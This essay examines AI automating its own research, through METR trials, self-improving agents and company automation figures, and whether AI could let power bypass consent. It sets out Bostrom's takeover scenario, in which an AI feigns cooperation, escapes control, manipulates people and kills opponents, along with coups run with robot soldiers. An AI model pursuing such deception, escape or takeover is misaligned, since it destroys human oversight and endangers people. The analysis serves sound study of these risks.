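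Their basic model gave 2.58, so researchers could replace computing power fairly easily. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the latest models, in which case each one needs more computing power as models grow. Allowing for this changed the estimate to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

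The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A different constant ratio would not matter, but one that changed could distort both results. Calculating the price of computing power differently also reduced the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

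Even successful experiments may not help much if the stock of computers is fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer techniques from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed. Together, the techniques they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

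Much more of the efficiency gain appeared as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimate that two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. Ho and colleagues had judged such scale-dependent gains negligible, but they inferred this from published results rather than from controlled experiments.

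If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the gains credited to better software came from larger computers. AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers could not repeat those gains, so the past return to research would overstate what they could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues counter that human researchers may have found techniques that suit large models because companies kept building large models. If computing power stopped growing, AI might look for techniques that work well at small scale, as university researchers already do.

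Training data could also run short. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies can remove the worst web pages from their training text only once, but AI can help create new practice problems. Ho and colleagues are more optimistic because they think most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data.

Human labour may be the last bottleneck if AI can run experiments but cannot judge which ones are worthwhile. AI might also be able to improve only some parts of the training process. Progress would then speed up for a time and stall once the other parts accounted for most of the cost.

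More capable AI earns more revenue, which could relieve some of the bottlenecks by paying for more chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include this revenue loop in a larger version of their model, but expect it to work more slowly than the loop through software. The revenue loop also depends on politics. They cite *The Economist*'s report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

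All these estimates rely mainly on data from a period when people did nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, so they can apply data about people to AI. This is misleading if AI has different strengths, for example if it finds the easy improvements quickly and then gets stuck. The rule of dividing growth rates also assumes steady growth, so it is least reliable when growth begins to accelerate.

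### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI can speed up its own development without improving at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI development. An AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

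For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithmic efficiency must keep carrying over to them. Suppose efficiency growth rises from 50% to 100% a year, but the share of each gain that carries over falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Growth in broad capabilities would then fall from 20% to 10% a year, even though AI research had sped up.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. The acceleration would probably extend to mathematics, software and perhaps parts of chemistry. It might still become broad if an AI system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovered a way for AI to learn from much less data or to keep learning after release.

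## Experiments and company records of AI doing AI research

Since 2025, several groups have directly tested how good AI is at AI research, and AI companies have begun to publish records of how much of their own research AI does. AI has done well on research tasks that a program can score, and much worse on tasks that require deciding what is worth doing.

### Systems that improve their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are almost never available for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it run commands and edit files.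 It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes an improvement to its software.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

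After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were practical, such as letting later agents view part of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

The system improved the tools around the language model, but the model stayed the same, as did the rules for keeping agents and choosing which one to modify.

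In a control experiment to test whether self-improvement mattered, the original agent made every modification, so better agents could not help build their successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which is direct evidence that improved agents were better at making further improvements. The gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best one 59.5%, although with OpenAI's o3-mini the rise was only from 23% to 33%.

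It is harder to tell how far such a loop could go. The first agent was deliberately simple, with only two tools, which left many easy improvements to find. The best agent roughly matched the leading human-designed open-source agent, but not the best commercial ones. A run took about two weeks and produced a new agent every four hours on average. In Ord's terms, the generation time was short because the loop skipped the slow step of training a new model.

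According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two later systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are. This could help because an agent with a poor score may still have excellent descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

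### AlphaEvolve and the 1% gain

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms of any kind. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Gemini models then propose changes, the function scores the resulting programs, and the best ones become examples for the next round.

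AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this piece must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Optimising the code took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

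This completes a small recursive loop, but people still chose the targets and wrote the scoring functions. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose answers a computer can score, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out anything requiring experiments by hand.

### METR's trials with software developers

Most AI research still involves people working with AI, so it matters whether AI makes them faster. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

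Those AI tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about current models. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence from AI companies is employees' beliefs, including the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the result unreliable because many developers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. Such trials become harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will work without it.

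### The expenditure horizon

Another approach is to compare people and AI agents working separately on the same problem. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. Below that budget the agent does better, and above it the person does.

METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By March 2026, the record was under 86 seconds. Two prolific contributors told METR that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 on six runs in which agents built on various AI models tried to beat the March record.

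The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, so these models had only been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, a $3,000 horizon means an agent can speed up training by about 1.2% before a person becomes better value.

Running such an agent a hundred times does not give a company a hundred times the gain. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents can reach only the lower branches, and once they have picked those apples, more agents find nothing. People are slower but can reach higher. If this is right, it weakens the growth models that treat more AI copies as more researchers, because the extra copies would all be searching for the same improvements.

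The estimates are rough because they rest on two interviews and an AI's reading of past contributions. AI companies may also have trained their models on this contest. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient set-up could have cut that, though METR doubts it would have raised the largest speed-up much. The comparison also leaves out people and agents working together, which may be the best combination. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out later.

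If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the horizon will no longer exist. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' for the same cost, even if companies still employ people to do it. The agents that METR tested were far from that point on NanoGPT.

### Open research questions

Entrants in the NanoGPT contest all try to improve one number, but researchers often have to work out what to measure and what would count as an answer. Some developers have tested AI on this kind of work by submitting its papers to conferences. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Such results are hard to interpret because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference,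 had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked authors from the original papers to review the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. Each reviewer had spent months on the same question as the agents. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for.

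Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

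Even so, the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments and methods "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents' ideas were initially close to those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

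The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own review never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better data or a different approach. It might therefore be possible to train agents on such reviews. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one.

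Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. NeurIPS rejects most human submissions, so a rejection alone would not show that AI was worse than a typical researcher. But scores this low suggest that the papers were not close to being accepted. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.

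AI has done better at research on AI safety when the goal was measurable. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, summarised by Kirgis and colleagues, several agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using a weaker model as its supervisor. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The agents did better than a limited human baseline, but a program scored their work by how well the trained model performed. The result therefore shows that AI can find better methods for a safety problem when people have already chosen a numerical measure of success.

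AI models' research judgement may be improving as well. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next step its models would take in a research session with the step a person chose. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project someone else has designed is easier than choosing the project or recognising when to abandon it.

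### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In one test, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run faster. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A computer measures the speed-up, so the result doesn't depend on human judgment.

The 52-fold figure means that the finished program ran 52 times as fast, not that Claude worked 52 times as fast as an engineer or that AI research sped up 52-fold. Any program that can become 52 times faster must have been very inefficient to begin with. Experts have already spent years working on the code that AI companies use to train their largest models, so it is probably more like the NanoGPT record, where another 1% speedup takes a person two days.

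Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of it was at level 5.

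The ratings came from Claude. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. A model may share the blind spots of the copy it is rating, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which would allow them to check a sample of the ratings.

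Even if the ratings are right, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If an engineer spends a day supervising Claude on a job that used to take a day, the job moves up to "leads" but the engineer saves no time. The sharp rise may also exaggerate how much Claude changed in six months. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them to level 4 at once.

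OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successes on tasks lasting four to eight hours. If OpenAI's 35% success rate is for the same tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help.

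Companies also choose which successes to advertise. In July 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6 Sol partly by saying that it had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes Sol's abilities and risks, does not mention this.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a survey of 18 people. METR notes that only 4 of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months to improve the software around it.

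### Why large gains have not doubled the pace of research

Despite the 52-fold result, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the speed of its overall AI progress. Both findings can be true because the speed of a whole process depends heavily on the parts that have not become faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent on programming and half on deciding what to test, waiting for experiments and checking results. If AI makes the programming 50 times faster and the other work still takes 50 days, the project takes 51 days, which is about 1.96 times as fast. Making the programming instant would save only one more day.

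The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, increasing *s* about seventeenfold, from 3 to 52, makes the whole project 1.96 times as fast instead of 1.5 times, a gain of less than a third.

Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2025. Reviewing the code then became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The overall gain could be even smaller than the law predicts, since more code means more to review. It could also be larger if researchers switch to projects that rely mostly on the work AI has sped up.

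Finishing a project twice as fast does not necessarily double the rate of progress either. At λ = 0.7, doubling that rate would take about 2.7 times as much research effort. Anthropic's finding therefore agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that AI's contribution was still below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Both could be out of date, because faster research shows up in a model's abilities only after the company finishes training it.

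Amdahl's law also implies that the pace could change quickly later on. The table assumes that AI makes its share of the work 50 times faster:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole | Limit if AI's share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 34 times | 100 times |

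Increasing the automated share of research from 25% to 50% makes it only about one and a half times as fast as before, but increasing the share from 90% to 99% makes it about four times as fast. A company could therefore automate most of its research with only a modest gain in speed, then accelerate sharply as AI took over the last few tasks. Those tasks would probably include the ones the agents failed at in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, such as choosing good data, dropping an approach that isn't working and judging whether a result answers the question.

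## Whether optimisation could take the place of persuasion and consent

A superintelligence could exist without governing anyone. To get from very capable machines to Shah's conclusion that power would rest on optimisation takes several further assumptions, most of which he leaves unstated. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems become the main means by which a society coordinates its members.
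2. They can do this without people's willing cooperation.
3. Power belongs to whatever secures coordination.
4. So persuasion and consent no longer matter as sources of power.

The argument depends most on the premise about willing cooperation. If a system coordinates a society only because millions of people choose to follow its instructions, they can stop, and whoever wants the system to continue has to keep them willing.

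### Coordination by machine

AI can coordinate public business to very different degrees. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so shape how people can take part in them. He illustrates the degrees with a tax office, using three terms from the debate about military drones. With a human *in* the loop, an algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human *on* the loop, it searches records constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses, but officials choose whether to act on them. With humans *out of* the loop, the machine does everything. AI coordinates the audits in all three offices, but only the last can run without officials' cooperation, and it still depends on taxpayers paying or someone making them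 pay.

Governments have reasons to move towards the last kind of office. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists competition with other states, lower costs, and the appeal of administrators that do not take bribes or build their own power bases. These reasons make it plausible that AI will take over much of the coordinating, but they do not show that any government would complete the move or be unable to reverse it.

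The premise that power belongs to whatever coordinates people is false as a general rule. Traffic lights coordinate every driver in a city, but the council that owns them can reprogram them or take them down. Danaher borrows a distinction from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who holds that prices structure what people do in a market, rules in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. Prices coordinate more people than any government does, but power in a market belongs to people who own a great deal or can change the rules of trade.

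In an automated system, power belongs to whoever can change the objective, overrule a decision or switch the system off. If nobody can do any of these things, it makes sense to say that the system itself holds power. Whether people keep these abilities depends largely on whether the system needs their cooperation.

### Hume on why rulers need opinion

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He argued that rulers are always outnumbered, so "Force is always on the side of the governed" and rulers have only opinion to support them. In his view, people obey because they believe that the government is generally useful, that its rulers have a right to power, or that the existing distribution of property is rightful.

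Hume accepted that fear and the hope of reward also help rulers, but he thought that neither could be the foundation of their power. A tyrant is one man whose own strength "can reach but a small way", so people fear him only because others obey him or are expected to. Hume applied this to even the harshest governments. The sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who did the driving, "like men, by their opinion".

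This kind of opinion is weaker than approval. A soldier who obeys only because he expects everyone else to obey has not endorsed the ruler, but he is still cooperating and could stop. Hume's argument therefore shows that rulers need cooperation, at least from the people with weapons, but not that they need elections, since most governments in history have ruled without them.

Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that people are so nearly equal in strength, and even in natural mental ability, that only their own consent could first have brought them under any authority. A superintelligence would not be anyone's equal in mental ability, and a ruler with enough armed robots would not be limited to one man's strength. By Hume's reasoning, human cooperation would stop mattering only if force came from machines that could run without people who might refuse to power, repair or direct them.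 A superintelligence without such force could give a ruler excellent advice, but the ruler would still need soldiers willing to obey him.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom considered how an AI might gain that kind of independence. In chapter 6 of his book, he names six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. He calls them "superpowers", and according to *Superintelligence 8*, the online reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Applying Hume's argument to the list suggests what each would still require from people:

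| Superpower | Use in a takeover | What it would still require from people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Chips and electricity, until machines can supply them |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Someone to carry out the plan, unless machines can |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, gaining support, getting people to act | An audience it can influence |
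| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure | That they do not disconnect the machines |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | Labour to build them, until robots can |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | That they honour its contracts and property |

Bostrom treats persuasion as part of social manipulation, which makes it one of several means to power. An AI that was poor at persuasion could compensate with other abilities, or use its skill in AI research to become more persuasive.

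In the reading group's discussion of the row on economic productivity, one reader worried that an AI might trade shares so well that it came to own trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets, or make every buyer turn up in person and sign on paper, than let one trader dominate them. In Hume's terms, the AI's wealth would depend on people's opinion about the right to property, which they can change. This protection would fail if the AI spent the money on weapons or allies before people reacted.

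In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI whose improvement now comes mainly from its own work prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and, if necessary, escaping from human control. In the final stage it acts openly, perhaps first killing people to remove opposition. Persuasion could be decisive during the secret preparation, when people could still shut the AI down, but it would hardly matter in the final stage. Anyone who thinks a takeover is possible therefore has reason to study machine persuasion closely, because an AI might need it to reach that stage.

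Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for complete world domination. Such an advantage could result in a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He based this partly on the long trend from small bands to nation states and international bodies, which is weak evidence because a trend towards larger units could stop well short of a single one.

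Bostrom's singleton need not end government by consent. His examples include a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic, whose inhabitants or their elected representatives would decide its goals. A singleton could arise because one group gained an overwhelming technological lead, or because most people came to support it, much as the United Nations followed a world war. On Bostrom's account, any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and a democratic one could do so with its people's consent.

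People might create a singleton by a free and informed vote, though, and later find that they could not undo it. Bostrom suggested that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. He also noted that a badly run state today may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them, or copy what they do better, but a singleton would have no neighbours.

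Critics doubt that intelligence would bring this much power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans far more powerful than other animals. Davis, who compared elephants with mice, objected that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Some members of the reading group credited human power to culture, much as Narayanan and Kapoor credit it to tools and knowledge. An AI could learn from human culture too, so this explanation does not rule out a powerful AI.

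Society might also adapt. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* discusses the view that people, unlike software, notice strange events and push back, so nobody can take over a society the way a hacker takes over a computer. It replies that some historical figures did gain enormous power, and that an AI could help one or more human proxies do the same. This reply is only partly convincing, since for every person who took over a country, many others tried and failed. The takeover it describes would also depend on persuasion throughout, because a human proxy needs followers.

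### Institutions that no longer need people

Consent could also come to matter less without a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and thought. If AI replaced that work and thought, the deliberate steering would weaken too, because people would have less to withhold.

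They describe three ways states depend on people. Most governments are funded by taxes on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and productive. Governments also rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and who come from the population they might have to repress. Finally, human legislators, officials and judges make and apply the laws, and they use discretion. AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence if machines produced most taxable wealth, did most of the policing and fighting, and drafted and interpreted most laws.

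Elections might continue but decide less and less. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant. A government able to predict unrest could head off protests before they put pressure on it. People might grow richer while their influence shrank, which would make the change easy to miss. This account does not require any AI system to seek power or disobey anyone.

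One objection is that people would notice optimisation replacing persuasion and consent, and would stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressure to automate comes from competition, so companies and states that keep people in charge may fall behind those that do not. Another objection is that institutions keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies. They answer that influence between institutions can work for or against the public. Their example is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

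Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. This protects people's living standards, but it makes people more dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues are persuasive on this point because the remedy is popular and its political drawback is easy to overlook.

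The best evidence for the claim that automation would weaken democracy comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was an established democracy when it became a major oil producer, and it has remained one. Oil money may entrench whatever institutions a country already had when the revenue began. If so, a democracy that automated late and carefully might survive. Pensioners also fit the claim poorly, since they do little paid work but have great influence in many democracies because they vote in large numbers.

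Neither example settles the matter, since Norway and its pensioners still rely on a country full of human workers, officials and soldiers. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has seen a society that did not need people. This makes the danger easy to underestimate, but it also leaves us without data on what would happen. They identify a pressure on institutions but do not measure its strength.

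The pressure may also be weak until automation is almost complete. When AI does nearly everything, the rest depends on the remaining human tasks, and the people who do them gain bargaining power. A few thousand engineers who could shut down the electricity supply might have more leverage than millions of office workers have now. This leverage would protect the engineers first, and the public only if the engineers took its side.

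Governments could check whether the process is under way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and measuring the proportion of major decisions at large companies that AI makes. A rising AI share would not by itself show that people had lost influence, since they might still own the systems and set their goals.

### Workers and soldiers that do not refuse

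AI could instead concentrate power in the hands of a few people. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the owners of wealth have always needed other people, but that AI and enough robots could end this dependence. A feudal lord relied on a steward, a blacksmith and peasants who knew how to farm. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared power partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories. They also had an interest in public schools and health care because they needed capable workers.

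Carvalho gives the example of a rich family with a car factory. Today the family sells cars, hires cooks and gardeners with the profits, and pays several taxes in the process. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and did its housework, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The government would have less money for everyone else, and the family would have no practical reason to support a universal basic income.

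The same change could affect armies. Suppose that an illegal seizure of power requires 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. On average, about ten will refuse, and the chance that nobody refuses is roughly 1 in 23,000. If robots replace the soldiers and the plot needs only 20 technicians, each equally likely to refuse, the chance that nobody refuses is 82%. Ten refusals might be too few to stop the plot. But soldiers watch one another, so real refusals are not independent. If one refusal encourages others, as often happens when a regime falls, the plotters' risk from a large force is higher than calculated here.

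Hume's point still applies to the 20 technicians. The plotters have to convince, pay or frighten them, so persuasion has not disappeared, but far fewer people now have to agree. A single person could do without anyone's cooperation only if they controlled machines that nobody else could alter or disable.

Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. The scenario is less plausible if AI becomes cheap. He thought cheap AI had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that others could download and run themselves. If small organisations and poor countries can run their own advanced AI, no company can coerce them by threatening to cut off access. But the most advanced uses might still need huge amounts of computing power, and governments might restrict AI for security reasons.

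Carvalho thinks cheap AI does not remove the risk entirely, because rich people with cheap robots would still have no need for workers. This seems right but incomplete, because other people would have cheap robots too. They could produce more for themselves, and perhaps defend themselves, so power would depend more on who owned land, energy and weapons.

The scenario also assumes that the powerful have shared interests. Rival politicians and companies often seek public support against one another, and might extend rights to get it, even if they no longer needed workers. Carvalho expects any moral commitment to democracy to fade as the rich live further apart from everyone else, though this is speculation. AI soldiers and officials would not necessarily obey every order. Developers could design them to refuse illegal ones, and legislators could require several people in different institutions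 to approve any use of force. These safeguards would have to be in place before someone gained enough control to remove them.

In Carvalho's scenario, power comes from owning and commanding machines, which the owners use for optimisation among other things. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that drifts away from what people want, possibly without anyone in charge. Both accounts explain how consent could matter less, but persuasion still has a role in each. Carvalho expects AI companies to spend money on getting people to accept their authority, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that exploit psychological weaknesses to influence people.

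Shah's conclusion groups persuasion and consent together, but persuasion could become a more important source of power while consent became much less of a limit on it. A government that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would easily obtain agreement and might willingly hold elections, but the votes would be poor evidence of what people would have wanted without its influence.

### An optimiser needs an objective

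Suppose that the machines work perfectly and obey whoever is in charge. Someone must still tell them what to maximise. Imagine that a government has to choose between two policies, and that an AI system predicts their results exactly. It scores each policy out of ten for growth and equality:

| | Growth | Equality | Total if growth counts 0.7 and equality 0.3 | Total if growth counts 0.4 and equality 0.6 |
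|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 9 | 4 | **7.5** | 6.0 |
| Policy Y | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | **7.2** |

With the first pair of weights, X is the best policy, with a score of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5. With the other pair, Y is best. The two policies tie when growth has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57, and X is better at any higher weight. A more intelligent system could predict growth and equality more accurately, but it could not work out from those predictions how much each one should count.

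The scoring scale can also change which policy wins. Suppose that growth has a weight of 0.55 and equality 0.45. On the scores in the table, Y wins by 6.9 to 6.75. If an official rescales the scores so that the better policy on each measure gets 10 and the worse one gets 0, X wins by 5.5 to 4.5, although the predictions and weights are the same. An official could therefore decide the outcome through what looks like a technical adjustment.

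Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. If so, intelligence would not supply the missing objective, and a superintelligence could pursue growth, equality or something that no human values. Philosophers who believe in moral facts might reply that a superintelligence would discover the correct weights. But they would still have to explain why it would act on them, and why people who disagreed should accept its answer.

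Shah's continuous stream of citizens' preferences would reveal a great deal about what people want, but it might not produce a single set of weights. Suppose that three voters rank three possible priorities for the system:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Growth | Equality | Environment |
| Ben | Equality | Environment | Growth |
| Chloe | Environment | Growth | Equality |

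Anna and Chloe prefer growth to equality, so growth wins that vote by two to one. Anna and Ben prefer equality to the environment. But Ben and Chloe prefer the environment to growth, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Every voter has a clear and consistent ranking, and the system has an exact record of all three, but whichever priority it adopts, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

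Someone could break the circle by holding the votes in a fixed order. If the first vote is between growth and equality, growth wins but then loses to the environment. If the first vote is between equality and the environment, equality wins but then loses to growth. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the result without changing anybody's mind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator.

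A system could ask people how strongly they feel as well as how they rank the options. Suppose that they score the priorities out of ten:

| Voter | Growth | Equality | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Chloe | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **14** | **16** | **13** |

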